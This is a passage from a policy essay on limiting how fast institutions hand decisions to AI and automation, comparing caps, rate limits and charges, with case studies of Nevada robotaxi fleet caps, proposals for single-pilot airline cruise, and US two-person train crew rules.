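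The regulator in the model also observes the level exactly. A rate limit needs more precise measurement than a cap because it depends on the difference between two uncertain numbers. If auditors grade 1,000 random claims each year and each result is accurate to within three points, the difference is accurate only to within about four. A true rise of five points could be measured as anything from about one to nine. To measure the rise to within one point for an office near 70 per cent, auditors would have to grade about 16,000 claims a year. Misclassification also biases the result. If auditors mistake one human decision in ten for a machine decision, and one machine decision in ten for a human one, a true rise of five points would be measured as four.

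Perfect enforcement is the least realistic assumption. No regulator can impose an infinite penalty, and the model has only one firm, so customers can't switch to a rival that has no cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments premature in hindsight, and say that society may still be some distance from needing any policy action. Their theorems support a particular form of limit once a regulator has a reason to impose one.

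### A limit or a charge

A regulator could also charge the office a fee for every claim it automates and let the office choose what share to automate. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when a fixed quantity does better than a price. Either method could achieve the same result if the regulator knew all costs and benefits, but their results differ when it is uncertain about costs.

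Applied to delegation, the quantity is the share of claims that people decide. To a good approximation, the expected advantage of a charge over a fixed quantity is

σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost, which is the cost of having people decide one more percentage point of claims. C″ is the rate at which this cost rises as people decide more, and B″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes, which is negative because the benefit falls. A fixed quantity is better if and only if the marginal benefit falls faster than the marginal cost rises. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect the comparison as long as it is independent of the costs, because it hurts both methods equally.

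Suppose the regulator wants people to decide 30 per cent of claims. With each extra point that people decide, the value of the next point falls by €6,000 a year and its cost rises by €2,000. The cost of each point may turn out €10,000 higher or lower than expected, with equal chances. People decide 30 per cent either way under a cap, but 25 or 35 per cent under a charge, which leaves society €50,000 a year worse off than the cap would. If the value of the next point fell by only €1,000 with each extra point, society would be €12,500 a year better off with the charge.

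The benefits of human work probably curve sharply in some places. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come. An office that needs 30 officers to keep urgent payments going during an outage would have the same problem if a charge left it with only 25. Skill may also fall faster as delegation rises. In the steady-state formula, an extra percentage point of delegation reduces skill by more than five times as much at 70 per cent delegation as at 30 per cent.

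The cost of having an officer handle each additional claim, however, may be nearly constant. A claim that takes two hours and 40 minutes costs about €107 at €40 an hour. If automating a claim costs almost nothing, the office will automate every claim at a charge of €100 and none at €115. A small error in the charge therefore produces a large error in the share of claims automated, so a fixed quantity is much better than a charge under Weitzman's formula. Real claims differ in difficulty, which makes the response less abrupt.

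Two of his other observations favour a cap. A fixed quantity does better when costs and benefits tend to be high at the same time, and a shortage of experienced officers would make them both expensive and especially worth keeping. A quantity can also be easier to enforce if an inspector can easily check whether an institution has met a standard but can't measure its exact output. An inspector may be able to tell that people decide at least 30 per cent of claims without knowing whether the figure is 34 or 41, but a charge requires the exact number.

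Charges work better when a regulator oversees many institutions whose costs vary independently. Institutions where human work is cheap can then keep more of it than the others, while the total stays fairly stable. If 20 offices with independent costs shared the work in the first example, the charge would have an advantage of about €21,000 a year instead of a disadvantage of €50,000. But if the offices all buy the same few AI models, a new release changes all their costs at once, and much of this advantage disappears. The formula also assumes that an officer in one office can replace an officer in another.

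Weitzman's regulator sets its instrument once and can't change it for a while. If it could adjust continually, and producers responded instantly, his comparison of prices and quantities would no longer matter. Delegation is also hard to undo, which his model leaves out. *The Irrelevance of Irreversibility* (Baldursson and von der Fehr, 2004) concludes that irreversibility largely doesn't change the choice between taxes and tradable quotas.

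In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) identify another danger of relying on a charge. Some technologies do no visible harm for years and then cause a disaster. Each year without visible harm makes the firm slightly more confident, and it may become just confident enough to pay a constant charge and continue, even though a regulator with the same belief would stop. They show that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. Under their preferred rule, the firm pays nothing extra to scale up to a hard quota and cannot go beyond it, so it remains free to respond to bad news before it reaches the limit.

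### Who holds the quota, and when it should rise

A cap for a whole sector lets firms divide the allowance according to their needs, but it also gives each firm a reason to automate before its rivals use up the allowance. A cap for each firm removes that incentive, but it treats firms with simple cases the same as firms with difficult ones, unless the regulator sets individual caps and accepts the lobbying that follows.

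Trading could correct some of these mismatches. Suppose ten offices must each leave 30 per cent of claims to people, but can pay one another to take on part of that share. The offices where human work costs least would keep their officers, and the others would automate everything. This is cheap, and it works well if the remaining officers can decide any office's claims in an emergency. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis, concludes that trading is never the most efficient option when the benefits of the regulated goods are independent or when the goods are complements. Keeping skilled officers in office A doesn't help claimants in office B if those officers can't handle B's files.

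The regulator must also decide whether offices may save unused growth for later. If unused growth expires, an office limited to five points a year has a reason to take all five each year, even if its system isn't ready. With unlimited saving, the office could wait six years and then move 30 points at once. Letting offices save one year's allowance would be a compromise that limits any jump to ten points.

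The cap can rise on fixed dates or when an institution meets a condition, much as a regulator might let a robotaxi company add vehicles in stages. Gan describes a similar choice for AI companies between rules that fix the dates of development and let the risk vary, and a risk ceiling, which fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. If the benefits office's cap rises by five points every January, the office knows when it will reach 40 per cent but not how skilled the officers will be by then. If the cap rises only after officers pass a test on files without the system's recommendations, their skill is more certain, but the date is unknown. The advantage of the second rule is that managers who want to automate more must first train their staff.

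In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model, the quota should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change. The regulator should therefore base any increase in a firm's quota on evidence it can check, such as audited error rates and test results, rather than on the firm having reached its quota or saying that its system is safe. An agency can make these changes faster than a legislature, but Weitzman warned that the more flexible body may also give in more easily to special interests.

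Announcing a limit can speed up delegation. If a legislature announces in January that growth above five percentage points a year will be illegal from the following January, an office at 10 per cent has a year to move as far as it can. If it reaches 30 per cent, it will be four years of permitted growth ahead of an office that stayed at 10. An exemption for existing systems would reward the rush even more. The regulator could count growth from each office's share before the announcement, but few offices will have kept the necessary logs. A reporting duty therefore needs to come well before the limit. Even that duty may alert institutions to the coming limit, so the legislature should specify from the start that later growth won't raise any office's baseline.

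### Whether adoption is slow enough already

These rules would be unnecessary if institutions were slow to delegate anyway. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that every stage of adoption limits how fast a new technology spreads. Developers must turn a capability into a product, users must learn to work with it, and organisations and laws must then adapt. They cite air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a tool, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan noted that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

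Official surveys also show gradual adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and early May 2026. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports 18 per cent around the turn of the year, with 22 per cent expected within six months. The latest survey in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from late September and early October 2026, shows 24.6 per cent, up from 17.3 per cent in November 2025. Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, the Census Bureau used to ask about AI in producing goods or services, and since November 2025 has asked about any business function.

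Data on the depth of use further support the objection. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 per cent used it only to augment tasks. Only 2 per cent of firms reported AI-related job cuts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

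But a count of firms can't show how quickly delegation grows within them. A firm that goes from delegating 2 per cent of its decisions to delegating 80 per cent counts as one AI-using firm throughout. Anthropic used AI in both February and August 2026, but its own index of the research work that Claude led rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent between those months. An AI company isn't typical, but a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses suggests a milder version of the same pattern. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), the share of respondents using AI rose from 56 to 86 per cent between 2024 and 2026. Among those users, the share applying it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 to 42 per cent, so such use spread from about 10 to 36 per cent of all respondents. The respondents were alumni of a Goldman Sachs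 training programme, so they don't represent small businesses in general.

Some of the natural limits can also disappear quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release, but that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The vendor had changed a default, and users didn't have to learn anything new. After two years of working with recommendations, the benefits office could likewise change a setting so that the system's refusals take effect unless an officer intervenes. A rate limit would require little more than record-keeping from an office that delegates slowly, but it would stop the benefits office from handing over most of its claims in an afternoon.

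## Fleet caps and permits for robotaxis

Regulators already put numerical limits on one kind of AI system, the self-driving taxi, or robotaxi. Robotaxis are easier to cap than benefit decisions because an inspector can count cars, and a company can't log one car as several. A fleet cap is a level cap measured in vehicles. It doesn't set the share of taxi trips delegated to AI, since 100 robotaxis might carry most of the taxi passengers in a small town and hardly any in a large city.

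A permit can limit the number of vehicles, the area they serve and the conditions in which they operate, such as the type of road or the degree of human supervision. It can also bar the company from charging passengers. A regulator can loosen one of these restrictions while keeping the others. Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, went fully driverless in Las Vegas in July 2026 but did not get permission to charge until August. A ban on fares also tends to keep a fleet small, because the company loses money on every ride.

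### Las Vegas, from ten cars to 5,000

In June 2026 Tesla was seeking a permit to run robotaxis in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla asked for up to 5,000 vehicles in the first 12 months, according to the *Notice of Application* (2026) from the Nevada Transportation Authority, which regulates passenger transport in the state. On 27 July the Authority issued an interim order for ten vehicles.

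Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, reports that the order confined the cars to a mapped corridor along the Las Vegas Strip. It barred pick-ups within a quarter-mile of the main airport unless the airport operator and other authorities agreed. Tesla also had to provide "appropriate human supervision" and report any crash, system failure or disabled car within five working days. The order barred passenger trips on roads with a speed limit above 45 mph, which press accounts often misreported as a 45 mph cap on the cars' speed.

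The limit of ten was temporary. An Authority spokesperson told Gioino (2026), in *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits*, that a hearing would decide on the full 5,000. At the hearing on 20 August, the commissioners unanimously approved three companies, as the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) announced the next day. Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in the first 12 months of its permit. Waymo and Aviari, a subsidiary of Uber, may run up to 1,000 each. Tesla's approval replaced the interim order, according to EVwire, so the 5,000 includes the original ten.

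The three ceilings add up to 7,000, but some reports put the total at 8,000. *8,000 Robotaxis Permitted in Nevada* (Herger, 2026) repeats the higher figure from the news site TechCrunch, but the numbers it lists for each company add up to 7,000. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, held a separate permit for 100 vehicles, which would bring the total only to 7,100. Someone may have counted Uber's 1,000 twice, once for each of its partners, Motional and Zoox.

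Zoox had gone through the process earlier and more slowly. It asked for no more than 100 vehicles in its first 12 months, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025). The Authority's *Order and Permit* (2025) then allowed 65 vehicles, for free rides only, while the application was pending. An amendment of July 2026 raised the limit to 100 and permitted fares. *Zoox, la compañía de Amazon, eliminará su límite de 100 robotaxis*, by the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3, reports that the Authority confirmed an updated permit that would end this cap on 25 September.

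| Permit | Most vehicles allowed | What became of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, June 2025 | 65, free rides only | Rose to 100 in July 2026 |
| Zoox, July 2026 | 100 | Ended on 25 September 2026 |
| Tesla, 27 July 2026 | 10 | Gave way to the August approval |
| Tesla, 20 August 2026 | 5,000 | Covers the permit's first 12 months |
| Waymo, 20 August 2026 | 1,000 | Covers the permit's first 12 months |
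| Aviari (Uber), 20 August 2026 | 1,000 | Covers the permit's first 12 months |

The Authority kept more control over where robotaxis operate than over how many there are. Under the August approvals, a company needs the Authority's consent to change the approved area or operating parameters, and can't serve the main airport until the county's aviation department agrees.

Uber's partnership with Zoox also shows how a company could exceed its cap through a partner. Dnistran reports in *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis* that Uber will draw its vehicles from Motional and Zoox. If a Zoox car that Uber dispatches counts towards Uber's 1,000, Zoox could put more cars on the road than its own permit allows. A cap meant to limit the damage from one company's software would have to count every car running that software, whoever holds the permit.

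### Evidence or request

Nevada's ceilings largely reflect what the companies asked for. Under the Nevada Administrative Code's *Issuance of permit* (2018), a permit must state any limit on the number of vehicles "based on the application fee paid". The code bases that fee on how many vehicles the applicant wants in the first 12 months, and it reaches $500,000 for more than 7,000.

The sequence of events supports this reading. The day before the hearing, Gioino thought Tesla probably had to start with ten cars because its record in Nevada was shorter than Zoox's, and that the Authority was using Zoox's expansion as a template for later permits. The commissioners then raised Tesla's limit 500-fold in one step. Tesla had not yet said when rides would start, so the commissioners had little or no evidence from the ten-car stage to judge.

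Ten robotaxis could not have produced much evidence about safety in the 24 days between the two orders. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, the ten would cover about 33,000 miles in that time. Human drivers would average 0.13 injury crashes over that distance, assuming they have four per million miles. In a full year, the ten cars would cover 500,000 miles, over which human drivers would average two injury crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-seven chance of getting through that year without an injury crash, so a clean record would prove little. With 100 cars, human drivers would average 20 injury crashes over the fleet's annual mileage, and a fleet only as safe as they are would have about a 1% chance of having ten or fewer.

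Even a very small fleet can reveal frequent faults, such as cars that block a junction every week. Injuries are rarer, so to learn about them a regulator has to allow a larger fleet or wait longer. A regulator could therefore raise the cap in steps, from ten cars to 100 and then to 1,000, with a review at each step.

The August decision involved some scrutiny, with a four-hour session and permits that require inspection records, insurance and an emergency contact reachable at any hour. But the ceiling was far above what Tesla expected to need. Eric Early, chief engineer of Tesla's Cybercab, told the commissioners that 5,000 "has always been a ceiling for us" and that he did not expect to reach it within a year. Dnistran reports that Tesla would be satisfied with up to 2,500. Electrek's *Nevada caps Tesla’s Vegas ‘Robotaxi’ fleet at 10* put the number of Tesla robotaxis operating nationwide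 without a human supervisor at about 20. If that is right, even the limit of ten may have constrained Tesla very little.

Zoox's higher limit also matched its request. In August 2025 the Authority told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that Zoox could have 100 vehicles and charge fares once it had submitted several outstanding compliance items. A decision would have had a better basis by the following summer, when Zoox said its cars had driven more than 3 million miles in Las Vegas. At the rate assumed above, human drivers would have had about 12 injury crashes over that distance, which is enough for a rough comparison. Yet the cap ended on a calendar date, when Zoox was still using about half its allowance or less. Gioino counted roughly 50 of its cars on the Strip in August, and Cadena 3 reported an estimate of just over 30 in the city the next month.

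Nevada's reporting rules make it unnecessarily hard to base an increase in a fleet cap on evidence. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (2026) requires a company to report its first six months of crashes within seven months of getting a permit, and its first 12 months within 13. A cap for the first 12 months therefore expires a month before the full report on those months is due. The reports must give the number of crashes and the amounts paid for injuries and damage, but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Their stated purpose is to check whether companies carry enough insurance. The Authority keeps them confidential and gives the legislature only aggregated figures. Nevada could fix much of this by asking for mileage and keeping each cap in place until it had reviewed the report.

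### The federal limit of 2,500

Federal law, by contrast, limits robotaxis according to the design of the car. American vehicle standards are written for cars with human drivers, so a car without a steering wheel or pedals breaks several of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can temporarily exempt up to 2,500 such cars a year. A robotaxi company that adds its driving software to a car with ordinary controls doesn't need this exemption, so the limit doesn't apply.

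On 30 July 2026 Zoox became the first company to receive an exemption for commercial robotaxis without human controls. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the exemption lasts two years and waives rules on features including wipers, mirrors and manual brake controls. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* puts the limit at 2,500 vehicles a year, so Zoox could deploy 5,000 over the two years. In effect, this limits how fast Zoox can add vehicles, whereas Nevada's ceilings limit fleet size.

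NHTSA describes its oversight of Zoox as "adaptable" and expects it to evolve with the company's technology. This would suit authorising the fleet in stages, but the announcement does not specify what Zoox must show before it can expand. Such conditions would matter more than the annual limit for some time, because Zoox had built only just over 100 vehicles by August, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026).

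Reuters' *Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that NHTSA based the federal decision on a finding that the vehicle was as safe as an equivalent one that met the standards. The agency also required extra reports on crashes and on cars that stop where they shouldn't. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, told PBS that there "really was no data behind the promises". The finding does not establish how well the software handles unusual events. Zoox recalled its software in July after one of its cars struggled to detect heavy smoke at an emergency scene.

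The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would raise the annual limit from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000. The present limit could hold back Zoox, which hopes eventually to build 10,000 vehicles a year, but the proposed one is well above that number. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps" in a letter of 22 July, quoted in *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026).

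In *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) wrote in June that the responsible House committee had reached no bipartisan consensus on the bill. The House left the bill out of its transport package, and the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, considered passage unlikely in the current session in its *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

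One part of that package comes closer to limiting delegation. It would set up a committee to recommend, among other things, how many self-driving trucks and buses one remote or fallback worker may be responsible for without making the public less safe. If a regulator applied such a ratio to robotaxis and set it at 20 cars per worker, a company with 5,000 cars on the road would need 250 qualified people on shift. The fleet could then grow only as fast as the company trained people to supervise it. A plain cap of 5,000 cars would not tie growth to training in this way.

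### What a fleet cap protects

A fleet cap limits how many cars a single fault can stop at once, so a cap of ten means that at most ten cars can be stranded. In Wuhan, more than 100 robotaxis stopped on 31 March 2026. Cars with human drivers also break down, but seldom by the hundred at once. Nevada's three new permits allow 7,000 cars in total, 5,000 of them Tesla's, so a fault in Tesla's software could strand up to 5,000. Dividing the 7,000 more evenly among the companies would reduce the number that one fault could strand, provided that their software was really different.

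The area a fleet operates in matters as much as the number of cars. A hundred stopped cars on one corridor could block ambulances and buses for hours, while the same hundred spread over a county might cause only scattered delays. Nevada's interim order kept Tesla's fleet small but concentrated it on one of the busiest streets in the state. A bigger fleet may disrupt traffic less if the regulator also allows it a bigger area.

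China reportedly froze new robotaxi permits nationwide after the Wuhan stoppage, and the freeze ended in July. A permit freeze stops new entrants and gives investigators time to find the cause, but the cars already on the road can fail again unless the regulator also orders changes to them. California's November 2026 freeway ban on Waymo limits where the cars can drive instead of how many there are, which makes more sense if the danger comes from high speeds or from stopping in fast traffic.

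Emergency scenes need still narrower limits. Fischer reports that NHTSA wrote to developers on 8 July about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some cars had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. A bill by Representative Kevin Mullin would let authorities order companies to keep their cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, and the companies would have two minutes to comply. Such an order would handle a fire on one street better than a fleet cap, because even one robotaxi can block a fire engine.

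Fleet caps also limit congestion and protect drivers' jobs. The proposed law in Washington DC, which would end the city's ban on driverless operation, combines vehicle caps with a per-mile tax. It would divide the revenue between a fund to support workers and the local transit authority. Industry representatives told a council hearing in July that both measures could hold the business back, while some residents feared for the livelihoods of ride-hailing drivers. London's trial involves 15 vehicles, and the London Assembly has called for fleet limits. A city can set limits more easily at that stage, before companies have bought thousands of cars and passengers rely on them.

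In Nevada, the state sets the fleet limit, but local governments bear some of the consequences. Clark County runs the fire service and the airport, yet state law restricts how far local governments may regulate robotaxi companies. A county spokesperson told Gioino that the county was "directly impacted" by the cars although it does not authorise them. A county worried about traffic may therefore want a much lower limit than the state does, but it has little power to get one.

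These limits do very little to preserve human driving skill. Clark County has about 2.5 million residents, many of whom drive their own cars, and a few thousand robotaxis will not make them forget how. No permit in the table requires anyone to keep practising driving. If robotaxis put taxi companies out of business, the city would first lose vehicles, dispatchers and people willing to drive for a living. Electrek estimates that Tesla's 5,000 is about 1,000 more than the number of taxi permits in Las Vegas, so Tesla alone could have more cars than the whole taxi trade. A stoppage could then leave passengers waiting even though many residents can drive. A rule meant to protect fallback capacity would have to keep a set number of human-driven taxis available, whatever the size of the robotaxi fleet.

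### What delay costs

A cap on robotaxis leads to more deaths and injuries if the cars it keeps off the road are safer than human drivers. The strongest crash comparisons concern Waymo. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of its driverless cars with those of human drivers in the areas where it operates. The peer-reviewed study found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists, and 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries.

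Waymo's researchers wrote the study, and its comparison with human drivers depends on adjusting for the streets they use and for crashes not reported to the police. The estimate for serious injuries also rests on few crashes. The study covers too few miles to compare deaths, since American traffic averages roughly one death per 80 million miles. But the differences for ordinary injuries are large enough that moderate errors in the benchmark probably wouldn't erase them.

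Suppose a cap keeps 1,000 robotaxis off the road for a year, and human drivers cover the 50 million miles the robotaxis would have driven. At four injury crashes per million miles, the human drivers have 200. If robotaxis have 80 per cent fewer, they would have had 40, so the cap leads to 160 more injury crashes. The increase is smaller if some of the passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, because their robotaxi trips would have added traffic instead of replacing human driving.

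The calculation applies only when a cap keeps cars off the road. Even if Tesla had wanted to bring its 20 or so driverless cars to Las Vegas at once, the interim order would have kept out about ten of them for 24 days. On the same assumptions, those ten cars would have prevented about a tenth of one injury crash in that time. The August ceilings do not reduce safety until a company has more cars ready than its permit allows.

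Waymo's safety record doesn't show that Tesla's or Zoox's cars are equally safe, and a regulator that relied on it to raise their caps could increase injuries. A company with tens of millions of driverless miles and a low injury rate has a strong case for a higher cap, while a new entrant has a case for enough cars to build up a record. Nevada, however, permitted 1,000 cars for Waymo and 5,000 for Tesla.

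## Minimum crews in aviation, rail and nuclear plants

A staffing floor sets a minimum number of people, unlike a fleet cap, which limits the number of machines. The floor limits delegation only indirectly, but it is easy to enforce. An inspector can find out whether an airliner has two pilots by reading the roster and checking two licences, without having to define what counts as a decision or work out who made it.

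A minimum crew rule doesn't limit how much of the flying the autopilot does. Suppose two pilots steer by hand for ten minutes of a ten-hour flight and the autopilot steers for the rest, which is 98 per cent of the time. If the autopilot steered for those ten minutes too, the airline would still comply as long as both pilots were present. Pilots also choose a way round storms, talk to controllers and deal with failures, but a rule that only counts pilots doesn't reserve any of those tasks for them.

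A minimum crew rule can still slow delegation by removing much of the financial reward. An airline that must pay two pilots on every flight saves little by automating the second pilot's tasks. This also gives the industry a strong motive to ask for a smaller minimum crew once a machine can do most of those tasks.

### The proposal for one pilot in cruise

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet aeroplane and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, according to Zon and Roelen's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025). American airlines also need at least two. Long flights need more because pilots' working hours are limited. An airline must add a third pilot when the planned duty period exceeds the limit for two, and a fourth when it exceeds the limit for three, according to Khaleej Times' *Flydubai Tel Aviv flight diversion*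 (2026).

Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault Aviation wanted to let one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other slept. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports that this would let some long flights leave with two pilots instead of three or four, and that the solo pilots would have to meet higher experience and health standards. Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) adds that an Airbus A350 flown this way would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure. Cathay Pacific had discussed smaller crews with manufacturers, while the head of Air France said they were not a priority.

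Pilots already take shorter breaks under a procedure called controlled rest, in which one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to recover before taking the controls. The manufacturers' proposal would leave one pilot alone for two to two and a half hours.

### What the simulator experiments found

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments. It then went through a list of situations, such as a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and asked what would change if one pilot faced each alone.

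*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how nine two-pilot crews flew an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In each crew, one pilot left the cockpit and the other had to deal with a passenger's worsening illness on one flight and the failure of two hydraulic systems on another.

Four of the nine solo pilots called their colleague back after the first or second message about the passenger. The other five waited for the fourth, when the passenger had a heart attack and a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Those who called early had less to do alone, but nearly all the pilots mentioned pressure not to wake a colleague, especially a captain, without good reason. One solo pilot decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and realised his mistake only when he explained the plan to the returning captain.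 This suggests that a second pilot helps, though in another crew the returning captain missed the same notice and also chose Lisbon at first.

In the hydraulic scenario, all nine solo pilots carried out the emergency checklists correctly. Three rated their mental workload above 8 out of 10. One pilot switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because this triggered another warning. Pilots said that the A350's automation made the failure manageable and that it would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

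The returning pilot was supposed to watch for 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Five of the nine did not fully follow this rule in the medical scenario, and six did not in the hydraulic one. They had been waiting in a briefing room or coffee bar and had not slept, so the rule must have seemed pointless. A pilot who had slept might be more willing to wait, but Zon and Roelen warn that people judge their own sleep inertia poorly. The experiment also included no crews with two pilots in the cockpit throughout, so it could reveal hazards but not how much worse, if at all, the solo pilots did than a normal crew.

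In a second experiment, the resting pilots did sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, planned to test ten crews in an A320 simulator but could recruit only five. Three of the resting pilots had to return after 67 minutes because an airport had closed, and an engine fire followed three minutes later. The other two rested for the full two and a half hours and faced the same fire 40 minutes afterwards. Both groups completed the fire procedure equally fast, though five crews are too few for a reliable comparison. One of the three pilots who returned early did not feel fit to act, so his colleague handled the fire alone. Pilots reported more fatigue and boredom during the solo period than before or after it, and Zon and Roelen report that several believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

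Some of what a second pilot does has no substitute yet. In a 1971 simulator study that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and no available instrument detects as wide a range of signs as a human can. A solo pilot also has nobody to cross-check decisions. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet while one pilot slept, that pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask. The length of the solo period is also a problem, because the solo pilot can't leave the seat and healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average.

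Zon and Roelen conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for solo cruise. They couldn't estimate how well the systems supporting the solo pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not provided details of them. Their conclusion doesn't mean that they found solo cruise more dangerous. EASA limits the conclusion to present cockpit designs. It wants the benefit of new technology, such as monitors of pilots' alertness, to be shown on normal two-pilot flights before anyone uses the technology to justify a smaller crew.

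The proposal may also save less than its supporters hope. Zon and Roelen expect no savings for airlines unless regulators also relax the limits on working hours, and they found no sign that regulators intend to. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried that if regulators did, an airline could plan a flight that would reach its destination within the legal hours only if one pilot slept through the solo period. Waking that pilot would then force the flight to divert, so the solo pilot would have a strong reason to struggle on alone.

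EASA had planned to decide on reduced crews by 2027, but in January 2025 it moved the date to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Flyer reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers the idea stalled for now. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, says some of Airbus's advanced automation projects may stay at the research stage for years. But work on the technology continues. In September 2026, EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, and developers were demonstrating cockpit systems in Cologne (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

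### Two pilots who can still fly

Two pilots are a poor backup for an autopilot if neither can fly well by hand. Simulator studies have found weaknesses in pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot, and regulators have responded mainly with advice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and its European counterpart, EASA, published a similar bulletin. The FAA repeated the advice in later guidance, including a 2022 circular on managing the flight path. None of these documents requires airlines to log a minimum number of hand-flying hours. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general criticised the FAA for not ensuring that airline pilots got enough practice.

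A binding rule requires American airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. A pilot who flies by hand for five minutes during each take-off and landing would get half an hour of practice in three months. This is a low minimum, but the two-pilot rule requires only that the pilots be present, not that they practise.

The two kinds of rules can work against each other. A long flight has only one take-off and one landing, so each pilot in a crew of four gets half as many chances to practise them as in a crew of two. A higher staffing floor therefore provides more rested pilots but may leave each less skilled, unless the airline makes up the lost practice in a simulator. The same would happen in the benefits office if it kept 60 officers to share the claims that 30 could decide.

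### Freight trains and driverless metros

The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) set a minimum of two crew members per train, except for certain one-person operations. Duane Morris' *Federal Railroad Administration mandates two person crews freight trains* (2024) explains that both must travel with the train and be able to communicate directly, so a railroad can't count a conductor who follows by road.

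The two-person crew rule has broad exceptions. Kaplan Kirsch's *FRA issues final two crewmember rule* lists urban rapid transit lines separate from conventional trains, passenger trains with approved emergency plans, some tourist trains, some slow freight trains and smaller railroads that already used one-person crews. Other railroads may petition for special approval. Some of these exceptions don't apply to trains that carry certain hazardous materials.

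The agency based its case mostly on the work the second crew member does. According to Progressive Railroading, its officials said that cutting a crew to one person could eliminate safety functions, and that without the rule a railroad could make that cut without assessing the risks or even notifying the agency. For example, a conductor can walk back to inspect a stopped train while the engineer stays at the controls. On a three-mile train, that walk takes about an hour each way.

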